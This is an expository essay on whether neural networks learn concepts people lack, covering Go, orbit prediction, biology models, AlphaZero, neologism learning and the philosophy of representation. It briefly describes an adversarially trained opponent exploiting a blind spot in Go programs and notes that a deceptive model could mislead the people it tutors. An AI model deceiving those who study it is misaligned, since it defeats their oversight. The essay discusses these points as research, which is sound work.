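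In another study, researchers trained a network called SciNet to compress a pendulum's past positions into three numbers and use them to predict how it would swing. One number tracked the spring constant and another the damping constant, while the third barely changed. The researchers recognised this easily because they knew which constants to compare the numbers with. Boge worries that in subjects such as quantum physics, the numbers might correspond to something no physicist has defined. The worry is reasonable, but Boge's worked examples all involve familiar quantities. They show that networks can find useful quantities without being told about them, but they don't yet show that networks have found unknown ones.

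An Actually Smart Hans and a Clever Hans can be hard to tell apart. In both cases, a network predicts well on test data using something researchers do not understand, and the difference may appear only when conditions change.

### A gap in superhuman Go programs

Such a failure can stay hidden for a long time, as it did in computer Go. Players capture a group of stones by surrounding it, so they must judge which groups are safe. In ordinary games, the best programs judge this far better than any person. But researchers who trained an opponent to beat these programs found that the programs misjudge cyclic groups, in which a player's stones form a closed ring. A program may treat the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human amateurs have learned to exploit this mistake and have won games that way.

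The representation these programs use in place of "this group is safe" matches the truth in nearly all the positions that strong players reach, but fails in some that they almost never reach. More games of the usual kind would probably not have exposed the difference, so someone had to search for positions in which the program was wrong. Once the error occurred, it was obvious because the rules of Go required the stones to come off the board. In medicine, people may not notice a similar gap for years.

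### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In Go the outputs were sometimes wrong, but a network's outputs can be almost perfect even when it has not learned the law that produced the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

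The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a sun and a planet depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

If the network already represented masses and distances as this law requires, it should need only a few examples of forces to predict others. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained it further on a small number of forces, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

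The five formulas show that the network's force predictions do not follow a single law, so it had not learned Newtonian mechanics in a form it could reuse. They are not evidence that the network had learned five separate laws, because a formula search will return a formula for almost any set of bad predictions.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in Othello. Probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, but that does not show what a network relies on when it learns something new. They trained networks on millions of Othello games and then taught them new tasks that depended only on the board. If two games led to the same board, a network should have given the same answer for both. A transformer trained on Othello did so no more often than an untrained one. When the researchers taught a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal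 moves as the right one. The network relied on distinctions that were accurate enough for its original task of predicting moves, but coarser than the board.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to choices in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, a linear probe recovered positions with an R² of only about 0.86. A network that encodes positions this inaccurately would have difficulty calculating distances, and therefore forces. Liu and colleagues gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to make it less sensitive to its own small errors.

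They then varied how many past positions it could use. Two are enough in principle, because over a short interval Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt²

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration towards the sun, which has size GM/r². The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path. Suppose GM is 1, the interval is 0.2, and a planet on a circular orbit has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull moves it 0.04 to the left, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network that receives only two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the force.

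When the network could use only two positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998. This network seemed to be fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. It also predicted later positions more accurately than the network that used forces, because a small error in one position has less effect on a curve fitted to many.

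So a network can represent something true without representing Newton's law, since the planets in these simulations do move in ellipses. Knowing the ellipse is less useful if a second star passes by, whereas Newton's law would still apply. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network needs the law to predict situations very different from its training data. They did not test this, and they did not intervene on the network's representations of the force or the ellipse to confirm that it uses them.

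The researchers found the ellipse in the network only because Kepler had described it four centuries earlier. Someone who knew about forces but had never thought of ellipses would have seen a network that predicted planets very well but represented the force rather badly, and might have attributed its success to a collection of tricks. Likewise, a network whose representation matches known medicine poorly may still be using an accurate description of lungs that doctors have not thought of.

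### Confirmations from biology and medicine

Biologists can often check a network's internal features against independent records. Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford University trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins. They compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database of expert descriptions of known proteins. One feature responded to a short pattern called a Nudix box. It also responded strongly to a protein whose Swiss-Prot entry did not mention that pattern, which suggested that the entry was incomplete. A separate database, InterPro, did list the pattern for that protein.

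The feature therefore correctly predicted a pattern that was missing from the records Simon and Zou had used to interpret it. But biologists already knew of the pattern, and its presence in this protein had already been recorded elsewhere. InterPro also identifies many patterns from sequences alone, so a match with it is less independent evidence than a laboratory measurement would be.

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its collaborators, was trained on DNA from all forms of life, without labels marking where genes begin or end. Using sparse autoencoders, researchers still found features in the model that match known boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes. Another feature responds to prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. Its activations matched the prophages that biologists had already marked in the bacterium *E. coli*, and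 it also responded to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections.

The response to the stored pieces is better evidence than the response to prophages, because researchers had used the prophage response to pick out the feature. It suggests that the feature tracks something about viral origin and not just one kind of inserted sequence. The evidence supports the claim that Evo 2 had learned a real biological category from DNA alone, though the category was not new, since biologists already knew where the stored pieces come from.

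The best candidate for new content comes from a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA circulating in the blood. Goodfire and the company Prima Mente examined the model in early 2026, and their analysis suggested that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths, but Goodfire and Prima Mente presented them as a new class of marker for Alzheimer's. They built a simpler classifier based on fragment lengths and reported that it also worked on an independent group of patients.

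If the result holds, the network led people to a previously unknown fact about a disease. But the length of a piece of DNA is an ordinary concept that anyone can understand. Fragment lengths can also depend on how long a blood sample waits before processing and how a laboratory prepares it. If clinics handled patients' samples differently from those of healthy volunteers, the difference in fragment length could be an artefact of that handling and still predict the diagnosis very well. Testing a second group of patients reduces this worry only to the extent that its clinics handled samples differently from the first group's clinics.

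In all three cases, people interpreted a feature in terms they already understood before testing it. None of the tests confirmed a distinction people did not already make, and none of the confirmations was a laboratory experiment on the thing the feature supposedly tracks.

### A ladder of evidence

These cases suggest a series of increasingly demanding tests, and researchers could apply them to direction 417 before anyone knows what it means.

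The easiest check is whether the direction still predicts disease on held-out scans, which come from the same hospitals but were not used in training. This rules out a pattern that the network memorised by accident. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described pass this test, and a direction that tracked the scanner would pass it too.

A test on shifted data is harder to pass because the data come from a source that has changed in some way. Researchers might use scans from other countries, other brands of scanner or younger patients. Ideally, they would choose changes that rule out the most likely false explanations. For example, comparing only patients scanned on the same kind of machine would rule out differences between machines. The failure in Go suggests that researchers should also search deliberately for cases where the direction fails, since a large but ordinary sample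 may contain none.

A direction can track something real and still fail on shifted data. An ellipse describes a lone planet's orbit very well but fails when another star comes close. Similarly, a direction might track a real condition that occurs only in adults, so its failure in children would limit the claim without refuting it. Reliabilists, philosophers who tie knowledge to reliable ways of forming beliefs, also care how widely a structure can be trusted.

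A new prediction is about something the network was not trained to predict and nobody knew when the researchers wrote the prediction down. Suppose they take 1,000 people whose scans look healthy to radiologists and record which 100 score highest on direction 417. Five years later, 12 of those 100 have developed lung disease, compared with 4 of another 100 people from the group, matched for age, smoking and type of scanner. The direction would then have picked up something the radiologists missed. The missing database entry is a small example of this kind of test, although its answer was already available elsewhere.

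Even a successful prediction can leave the cause unclear. Freiesleben mentions credit models that rate people as more likely to repay a loan if they buy a bird. People with more pets may be more likely to repay loans, but buying a pet would not make anybody more creditworthy. Similarly, Direction 417 might track a harmless effect of living in a polluted city, while the pollution causes the disease through a different mechanism.

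Researchers can separate such explanations by changing something in the world and seeing whether the score changes. They could scan the same people on two machines on the same day. If the scores differed between machines, the direction would at least partly track the machine. They could also give a randomly chosen half of a group of patients a drug that reduces inflammation in the lungs. If scores fell only among the treated patients, that would be good evidence that the direction tracks inflammation or something closely connected with it. Ablation changes the score inside the network but not the lungs, so it can only test a claim about the model.

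Testing a representation on held-out data, shifted data or new predictions requires only the scores and a record of what happened to the patients, but experiments usually require a guess about what to change. Researchers who have no idea what direction 417 tracks can still compare lung tissue from people with high and low scores, but they may not know which of thousands of measurements to take. People can therefore gather evidence that a structure tracks something real without being able to interpret it, but the most convincing evidence is much harder to get.

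## Teaching a network's concept to people and giving it a name

People often learn a concept from examples before anyone defines it for them. Radiologists could learn direction 417 the same way. Researchers who didn't know what it meant could show them scans that score high and low along it, then ask them to judge new scans. If the radiologists did better than before, the examples must have given them information they could use on new cases.

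What the radiologists had learned would depend on how their answers were marked. If they were marked on agreement with the direction's score, they might only have learned to recognise a brand of scanner. If they were marked on predicting who falls ill, their success would also support the claim that the direction tracks something about illness. The difference matters less in chess, because a program that beats every grandmaster usually has the better move, so a player who learns to agree with it will usually play better.

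### Finding concepts in AlphaZero's choices

AlphaZero uses a neural network to evaluate positions and suggest moves, and a search to explore how play might continue. The search ends with a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of their study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used these preferences instead of human labels.

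Suppose AlphaZero prefers a line because it gains space. Activations along that line should then score higher in some direction than activations along a rejected line. If z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activations after move t in the preferred and rejected lines, the researchers looked for the vector v that would

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_n|, such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it, so they minimise the sum, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so the preferred line presumably has to score higher by some margin.

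Suppose the margin is 1 and the layer has three neurons. The preferred line produces the activations (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 0, 1), and the rejected line produces (1, 1, 3) and then (2, 1, 1). The best vector is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the second and third neurons no weight. The preferred line scores 1.5 and 2, and the rejected line scores 0.5 and 1.

The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them might be arbitrary. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two versions of the program chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which gives it an expected score of about 61% against the other.

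This search needs no list of chess concepts, unlike the probes that Lomasov and colleagues trained. But, as with probes, a direction's success on the examples used to find it proves little. The activations have 16,384 entries and one position supplies far fewer conditions, so many of the vectors found this way would be useless in any other position.

### Filters for teachable and new concepts

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected other positions, which they call prototypes, in which AlphaZero's preferred line also scored higher on that vector than a rejected one. The student network was a version of AlphaZero saved partway through training that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on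 the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student reached a level on the concepts they illustrate that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. However, the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions. The prototypes apparently improved their chess in general, so not all of the improvement was specific to one concept.

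The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varies. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

The error is the squared length of the part of the vector left over. For example, suppose k is 1 and the vector is (0.6, 0.8). If the main direction in human games is (1, 0), the part left over is (0, 0.8) and the error is 0.64. If the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1), the part left over is (0.6, 0) and the error is 0.36. The novelty is the difference, 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates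 would pass both filters.

The novelty score compares games rather than players' understanding, and a grandmaster may fully understand an idea that rarely comes up in human play. The score is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a concept lies outside H, the representations people can relate to their own concepts.

The teachability filter also limits the conclusion because it keeps only what a network can learn quickly from examples. The study therefore cannot show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. If AlphaZero has any untranslatable representations, they may well be among the 97.6% that the filter removed, along with a lot of noise.

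### Four world champions

Four grandmasters, who had all won world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each was given three or four concepts and first solved four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw the concepts labelled. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

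| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The journal article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which fits the 44% in the 2023 version, or 7 of 16, better than 7 of 15.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to bring it into play. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance slightly exposed Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. After this sacrifice, White is better if Black's pawn has advanced but has a losing position if it hasn't.

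In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plans to sacrifice a pawn that shelters its own king. The grandmaster called this idea "not natural". After studying AlphaZero's lines, the same player went from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept to solving two of four new ones. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They found that the concept's vector was connected to those for known concepts such as space and recapturing pieces, but they consider their descriptions incomplete. If the player did learn the concept, then people can learn a network's distinction before anyone can define it.

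The evidence that the players learned these particular concepts is weaker. The network students were compared with others that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the grandmasters had no control group. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, they may have started to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that players of this strength already look for such moves. Each player studied different concepts, so the researchers could have checked by testing each player on concepts that only the others had studied. If the players had improved equally on those, they would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style.

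Scoring by AlphaZero's move may also have counted almost equally good moves as wrong, and a player could gain points by getting better at guessing what AlphaZero would do.

The statistics are also less certain than they look. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level for 3 and fell for 2. Any 13 whole numbers with that pattern and average have a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain would be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would go in the same direction about 11% of the time.

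Schut and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept, which seems right. It is good evidence that even world champions can learn something from positions chosen by this method, but only suggestive evidence that they learned the distinction encoded in the vector.

### Training a new word

Puzzles suit grandmasters, who are used to learning from them. In other subjects, people may need a word for an unfamiliar concept before they can discuss it. In a position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that researchers should create these neologisms. A new word is shorter than a full description, and it can be combined with other words, as "house" is in "houseboat". It also needs to have a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, and a word like "thing" is too general.

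They accept that having a word for a concept is not the same as understanding it. A new word designates a structure, which people still have to interpret. They hope the language model can help with that interpretation.

A language model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, before doing anything else with it. In neologism learning, researchers add one new token and adjust only its embedding, leaving every other number in the model fixed. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, used prompts such as "How do I get promoted?" followed by a request for a certain kind of answer, with the new word naming the kind. If w is the new word and E_w its embedding, training solves

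minimise over E_w the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

Here x is the prompt, y_c is an answer that shows the concept, and y_r is the model's usual answer. The loss L is low when the new word makes y_c likely, both in absolute terms and relative to y_r. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

The researchers trained new words for seven simple concepts in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, using 2,100 examples for each. They asked the model what each new word meant. To check its answers, they replaced the word in the original prompt with the model's description and measured whether the description had the same effect. They call this plug-in evaluation. It resembles the test used for natural language autoencoders, except that the description has to reproduce behaviour instead of an activation.

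They report how much of the gap between ordinary answers and training answers each version closes. For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the one-sentence concept averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, so answers averaged about two sentences.

| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
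| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked surprisingly well, considering that training never included a description of any concept. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote them after reading Gemma's answers to twelve questions about the word, so they are not purely Gemma's own account. The answers could also show the behaviour as well as describe it. An answer full of "like", for example, would reveal the concept even if it never mentioned the habit.

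A description can also pass the test without meaning the same thing as the word. The description for wrong answers, for example, includes an instruction to produce a random word or a string of random characters. A score for wrongness can't separate random characters from a fluent paragraph with factual errors, because both are wrong answers. Plug-in evaluation would be stricter if it compared several properties of the answers.

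The description for "like" closed only 32% of the gap, although anyone can understand the habit. As with the hidden triggers, a model's failure to describe something is poor evidence that people can't understand it.

### Words that work for models but puzzle people

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms, some of its answers were strange. It suggested "lack" for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. When they then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training answers. The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. When asked for a tiramisu recipe in this way, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, reports that asking for a single-sentence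 answer does not produce the same terse tone.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Another example is "unrivaled", which made answers more flattering and closed 25% of the gap.

These words show that models can make associations people would not predict, but they don't show that models have concepts people don't have. Brevity and flattery are familiar concepts, and "lack" is only an odd way to ask for brevity. Even that association is partly understandable, since a very short answer lacks most of what a long one contains.

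Some of the strange synonyms may also be leftovers from training. Each new embedding started as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Gemma's synonyms seem to reflect these starting words, even though training had changed the embeddings' effects. Researchers could test this by training an embedding for the same concept from several unrelated starting words and keeping only the synonyms that recur.

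In these experiments, people chose the concept and taught it to the model. Two others come closer to teaching people a concept of the model's. In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model score several of its own answers to each question, and trained a word on the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. The word therefore stands for whatever Gemma scores highly. When they used the word to ask for extremely good answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for extremely "not good" ones. In one example, the request for a "not good" tiramisu recipe produced a refusal, and refusals were often the answers that Gemma scored lowest. The researchers had not trained the word with "not", so it combined with ordinary language to some extent.

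The later study trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. This property has an exact definition, but people have no everyday concept for what such answers have in common. Prompts containing the trained word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts containing five examples instead. Examples worked better for simpler concepts, such as short answers.

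A word for Gemini's preferences can therefore control a model without telling people what those preferences are. To use the method on an unfamiliar internal structure, researchers could collect answers that a model gives when the structure is active and when it isn't, train a word on the difference, and ask the model to explain the word. They would have no familiar meaning to compare the explanation with, so they would have to rely on plug-in evaluation. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, nobody has established when models can describe what they have learned this way.

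### Learning through dialogue

Unlike a single description written for every reader, a tutor can find out what a student already knows. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and learn from AlphaZero's replies why their plans fail. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious approach, which they call agentic interpretability. A language model holds a long conversation with a user, works out what the user understands, and uses this to help the user understand the model.

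Their proposal draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks they cannot yet do alone but could do with help. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk and is teaching a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play. It could name a new concept, design puzzles that depend on that concept, and answer questions as the player improves. This example is hypothetical, as are their others.

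The approach depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead the people it teaches, and recommend examining a model's internals directly where safety is at stake. They also suggest combining the two methods by asking a model to explain its behaviour while researchers change its activations. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanation consistent with evidence the researchers could see for themselves.

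Even an honest tutor could teach something false, since language models can give fluent explanations that are wrong, and students couldn't rely on their feeling of understanding to detect the error. Kim and colleagues point out that evaluation is difficult because the student's replies shape the lesson, so no two people receive the same one. Researchers could still compare results by randomly assigning some players to the tutor and others to the same amount of time with ordinary puzzles, then giving everyone new positions to solve without help. This would show whether the conversations had taught the players anything useful, but not whether the tutor had accurately described its own concept.

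### When a new concept conflicts with old ones

AlphaZero's plans seemed unnatural partly because they went against principles that grandmasters rely on, such as protecting the king and keeping valuable pieces. To learn the concepts behind such plans, people may have to revise their existing concepts. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) try to detect where such revision is necessary.

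They imagine someone who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But a diver who descends into the ocean gets closer to both. The navigator is missing the concept of depth. Learning it would also overturn the navigator's belief that the two distances always change in opposite directions.

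To find such cases in a network, Parisini and colleagues compare two sets of directions in its activations. One set comes from a concept bottleneck model, which has to estimate a list of human concepts and use only those to make its prediction. The other comes from a sparse autoencoder, which uses no labels. They measure the similarity of any two directions on a scale from −1 to 1. Let Z be the similarity between two human concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to an unlabelled direction. The three are frustrated if

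sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

Suppose the two distances have a similarity Z of −0.6, and their similarities to depth, S₁ and S₂, are −0.5 and −0.4. Depth has a negative similarity to both distances. Since the distances also have a negative similarity to each other, one would expect anything with a negative similarity to the first to have a positive similarity to the second. The three are frustrated because the product S₁ × S₂ is 0.2, which is positive, while Z is negative. The size of the product measures how strongly they are frustrated.

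To measure similarity, Parisini and colleagues train a third, unrestricted classifier on the same task instead of using the ordinary cosine. They count two directions as similar if moving along either changes this classifier's prediction in much the same way, averaged over inputs about which it is unsure. The average is essential because the signs could never conflict if the classifier were equally sensitive to the same direction for every input.

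They tested the measure on simulated treasure hunts, in which a model had to decide whether a treasure was nearby, with the distances to the poles as its only human concepts. Over 50 simulations of each kind, frustration was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one, where depth does not affect the distances (p = 0.005). Ordinary cosines did not differ clearly between the two (p = 0.12). Parisini and colleagues also report that they found frustration in real language and vision models, and that adding the missing concept to a bottleneck model changed how its other concepts were related.

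The measure could flag a gap in people's concepts before anyone knew what was missing, but the same pattern of signs can occur when nothing is wrong with those concepts. Suppose every day is rainy, snowy or clear. Each kind of weather rules out the other two, so all three pairs are negatively related, like the two distances and depth. Someone who had labelled only rain and snow would find that an unlabelled feature for clear skies conflicted with both, but understanding that feature would not change their beliefs about rain or snow. Researchers would still have to interpret the conflicting feature to know whether their concepts needed revising.

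## Whether a representation nobody can translate has a meaning

Suppose direction 417 affects the network's predictions and helps forecast who falls ill, but nobody can learn to recognise what it responds to and every attempt to describe it fails. To call it an untranslatable representation, we need a reason to believe it has a meaning. Its causal effect on the network's output is not enough, because a computer's power supply also helps cause the computer's output, and nobody thinks the voltage represents anything.

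Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. On a map, the vehicle is the printed lines and the content is the arrangement of the streets. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, so a "curve feature" may be a neuron or the curve it detects. Researchers learn about the vehicle when they ablate direction 417 or find it again in a second training run, but the direction could pass all such tests and have no content.

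### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

The best-known argument against untranslatable meaning is about languages. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) considers whether some speakers might have concepts so foreign that nobody could translate any significant part of their language into ours. One quick objection is that any evidence that we cannot interpret an activity is also evidence that it is not speech. Davidson agrees but thinks this claim needs an argument, because without one it just makes translatability part of the definition of a language.

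Davidson asks what else could make something a conceptual scheme. One answer is that a scheme organises the world. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so a scheme that organises the world has to pick out things in the world, and its concepts would then be much like ours. Another answer is that a scheme fits all the possible evidence, which Davidson thinks amounts to being true. An alien scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable". Davidson replies that we do not understand truth apart from translation. For example, we explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German.

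An interpreter would not help. Davidson imagines a Saturnian whose language we can translate and who claims to translate Plutonian, which we cannot translate. We would have to ask how we knew that the Saturnian was translating, and whether we had understood the claim. The same doubt would arise if one AI model reported that it understood another model's untranslatable feature.

This argument is about total failures of translation, and direction 417 would be a partial failure. The same network presumably also represents ribs and fluid, which radiologists recognise. Davidson accepts that we can make sense of local failures because we successfully translate so much around them. A language may have a simple predicate that no predicate of ours matches, as long as both languages refer to the same objects. Researchers have access to the same scans as the network, so they can say that the direction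 sorts those scans in a way that no human term does.

Davidson argues that when translation fails only in part, no general principle can settle whether people who differ from us have different beliefs or different concepts. Suppose a ketch sails by and a friend calls it a "yawl", a similar boat with its smaller mast further back. The friend may have mistaken the boat or may use the word differently. Similarly, if a unit that usually responds to aeroplanes also responds to a striped pipe, the response may be a false detection of an aeroplane or a correct detection of a shiny tube.

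### Nagel's reply

Thomas Nagel took Davidson to be saying that nothing can exist unless people could conceive of it. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, reconstructs Nagel's argument against this view. People whose mental age stays at nine can never understand some things that other adults understand. There might likewise be beings who understand truths that we never could. We can think that such truths exist because we can apply general ideas like existence and truth to things we have no specific idea of.

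Edward objects that this explains why the view is natural but doesn't answer philosophers' reasons for rejecting it, such as Davidson's claim about truth and translation. He prefers the example of a child who knows how to play chess and sees a player resign. The opponent could force checkmate in four moves, and one can explain how using only concepts the child has, such as "king" and "move", but the child can never follow the explanation. So there may be truths that our concepts can express but we can't understand, and Davidson can deny that there are untranslatable truths without limiting reality to what people can understand. Many candidates for M−H, the representations people cannot relate to their concepts, may be like this, since a list of coordinates describes a direction without making it understandable.

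Nagel's argument is about what might exist, so it cannot show that any particular structure represents something inconceivable, but it does suggest what could count as evidence. A child who sees an adult predict an eclipse to the minute has good reason to think that the adult understands something, even if the child could never learn what. Davidson could reply that the child recognises the success only because they both have the concept of an eclipse. Doctors can recognise success in the same way with direction 417, because they know what illness is and can check the predictions. The theorem about natural latents doesn't rule out such cases either, because it guarantees a translation only under conditions that a network that predicts better than we do does not meet.

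### Information and use

Successful predictions are evidence that direction 417 is connected to something in patients, but a connection may not be enough for meaning. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science and offers an experimental test for each. By these criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses this information for its task, and an activation could misrepresent the property. Harding deliberately leaves open whether a network's states mean anything independently of human interpretation.

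The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property, measured in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after observing the activation. In the imaginary study of direction 417, 12 of the 100 people with the highest scores developed lung disease, compared with 4 of the other 100. The uncertainty about whether someone developed the disease is 0.402 bits, and knowing their group reduces it to 0.386, so the direction carries about 0.016 bits of information about the disease.

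Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that a state's content need not be whatever it correlates with most strongly. An animal may rely on a weak sign of a predator because missing one could kill it. The harder problem is that direction 417 also carries information about age, the scanner and the network's own earlier layers. Baker and colleagues describe a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The neuron carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a piece of texture, and that information alone gives no reason to say it represents one rather than another.

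Harding tests whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and checking that the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If researchers remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model switches to "was" instead, they have probably disturbed something else.

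Nobody knows what kind of damage to expect from ablating direction 417. Researchers can show that ablating it changes the predictions, but this may not show that the network uses it as a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that a map of Toronto can soak up spilled milk, but what the map shows about the streets makes no difference to this effect. Likewise, a high score along direction 417 might change the predictions only by shrinking the rest of the activation when the next layer rescales it. Researchers could test for this by shrinking the rest directly and checking whether the predictions change in the same way.

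The ablation should also leave other information intact. Harding accepts that some of the other properties to check will be "alien". An experiment on one unnamed feature might therefore disturb another without anyone knowing to check for the disturbance.

### Error without a known content

Someone who puts on glasses that flip their view may reach to the left for a cup on the right. Baker and colleagues point out that this person's visual states carry as much information about the cup as before, so the amount of information cannot explain the mistake. A natural explanation is that the states misrepresent where the cup is. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's view, a state carries the information that the cup is on the left only if the cup is on the left. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if representation required carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible.

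To test for error, Harding starts with an input the network gets wrong. For example, the language model BERT might judge "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers would change the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, while keeping other information the same. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

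The researchers can do this because they know that "waltzes" is a noun, but nobody knows the right answer for direction 417. Suppose two scans score high, one of inflamed lungs from a fixed scanner and one of healthy lungs from a portable scanner. If the direction represents inflammation, the score for the healthy lungs is an error. If it represents portable scanners, the score for the inflamed lungs is the error. If it represents "inflammation or a portable scanner", both scores are correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If a state's content includes everything that triggers it, the state can never be wrong.

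The examples that activate a unit are at best some of the things that fall under a concept, as Räz notes in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022). They leave the concept's meaning open, and collecting more of them does not solve this problem.

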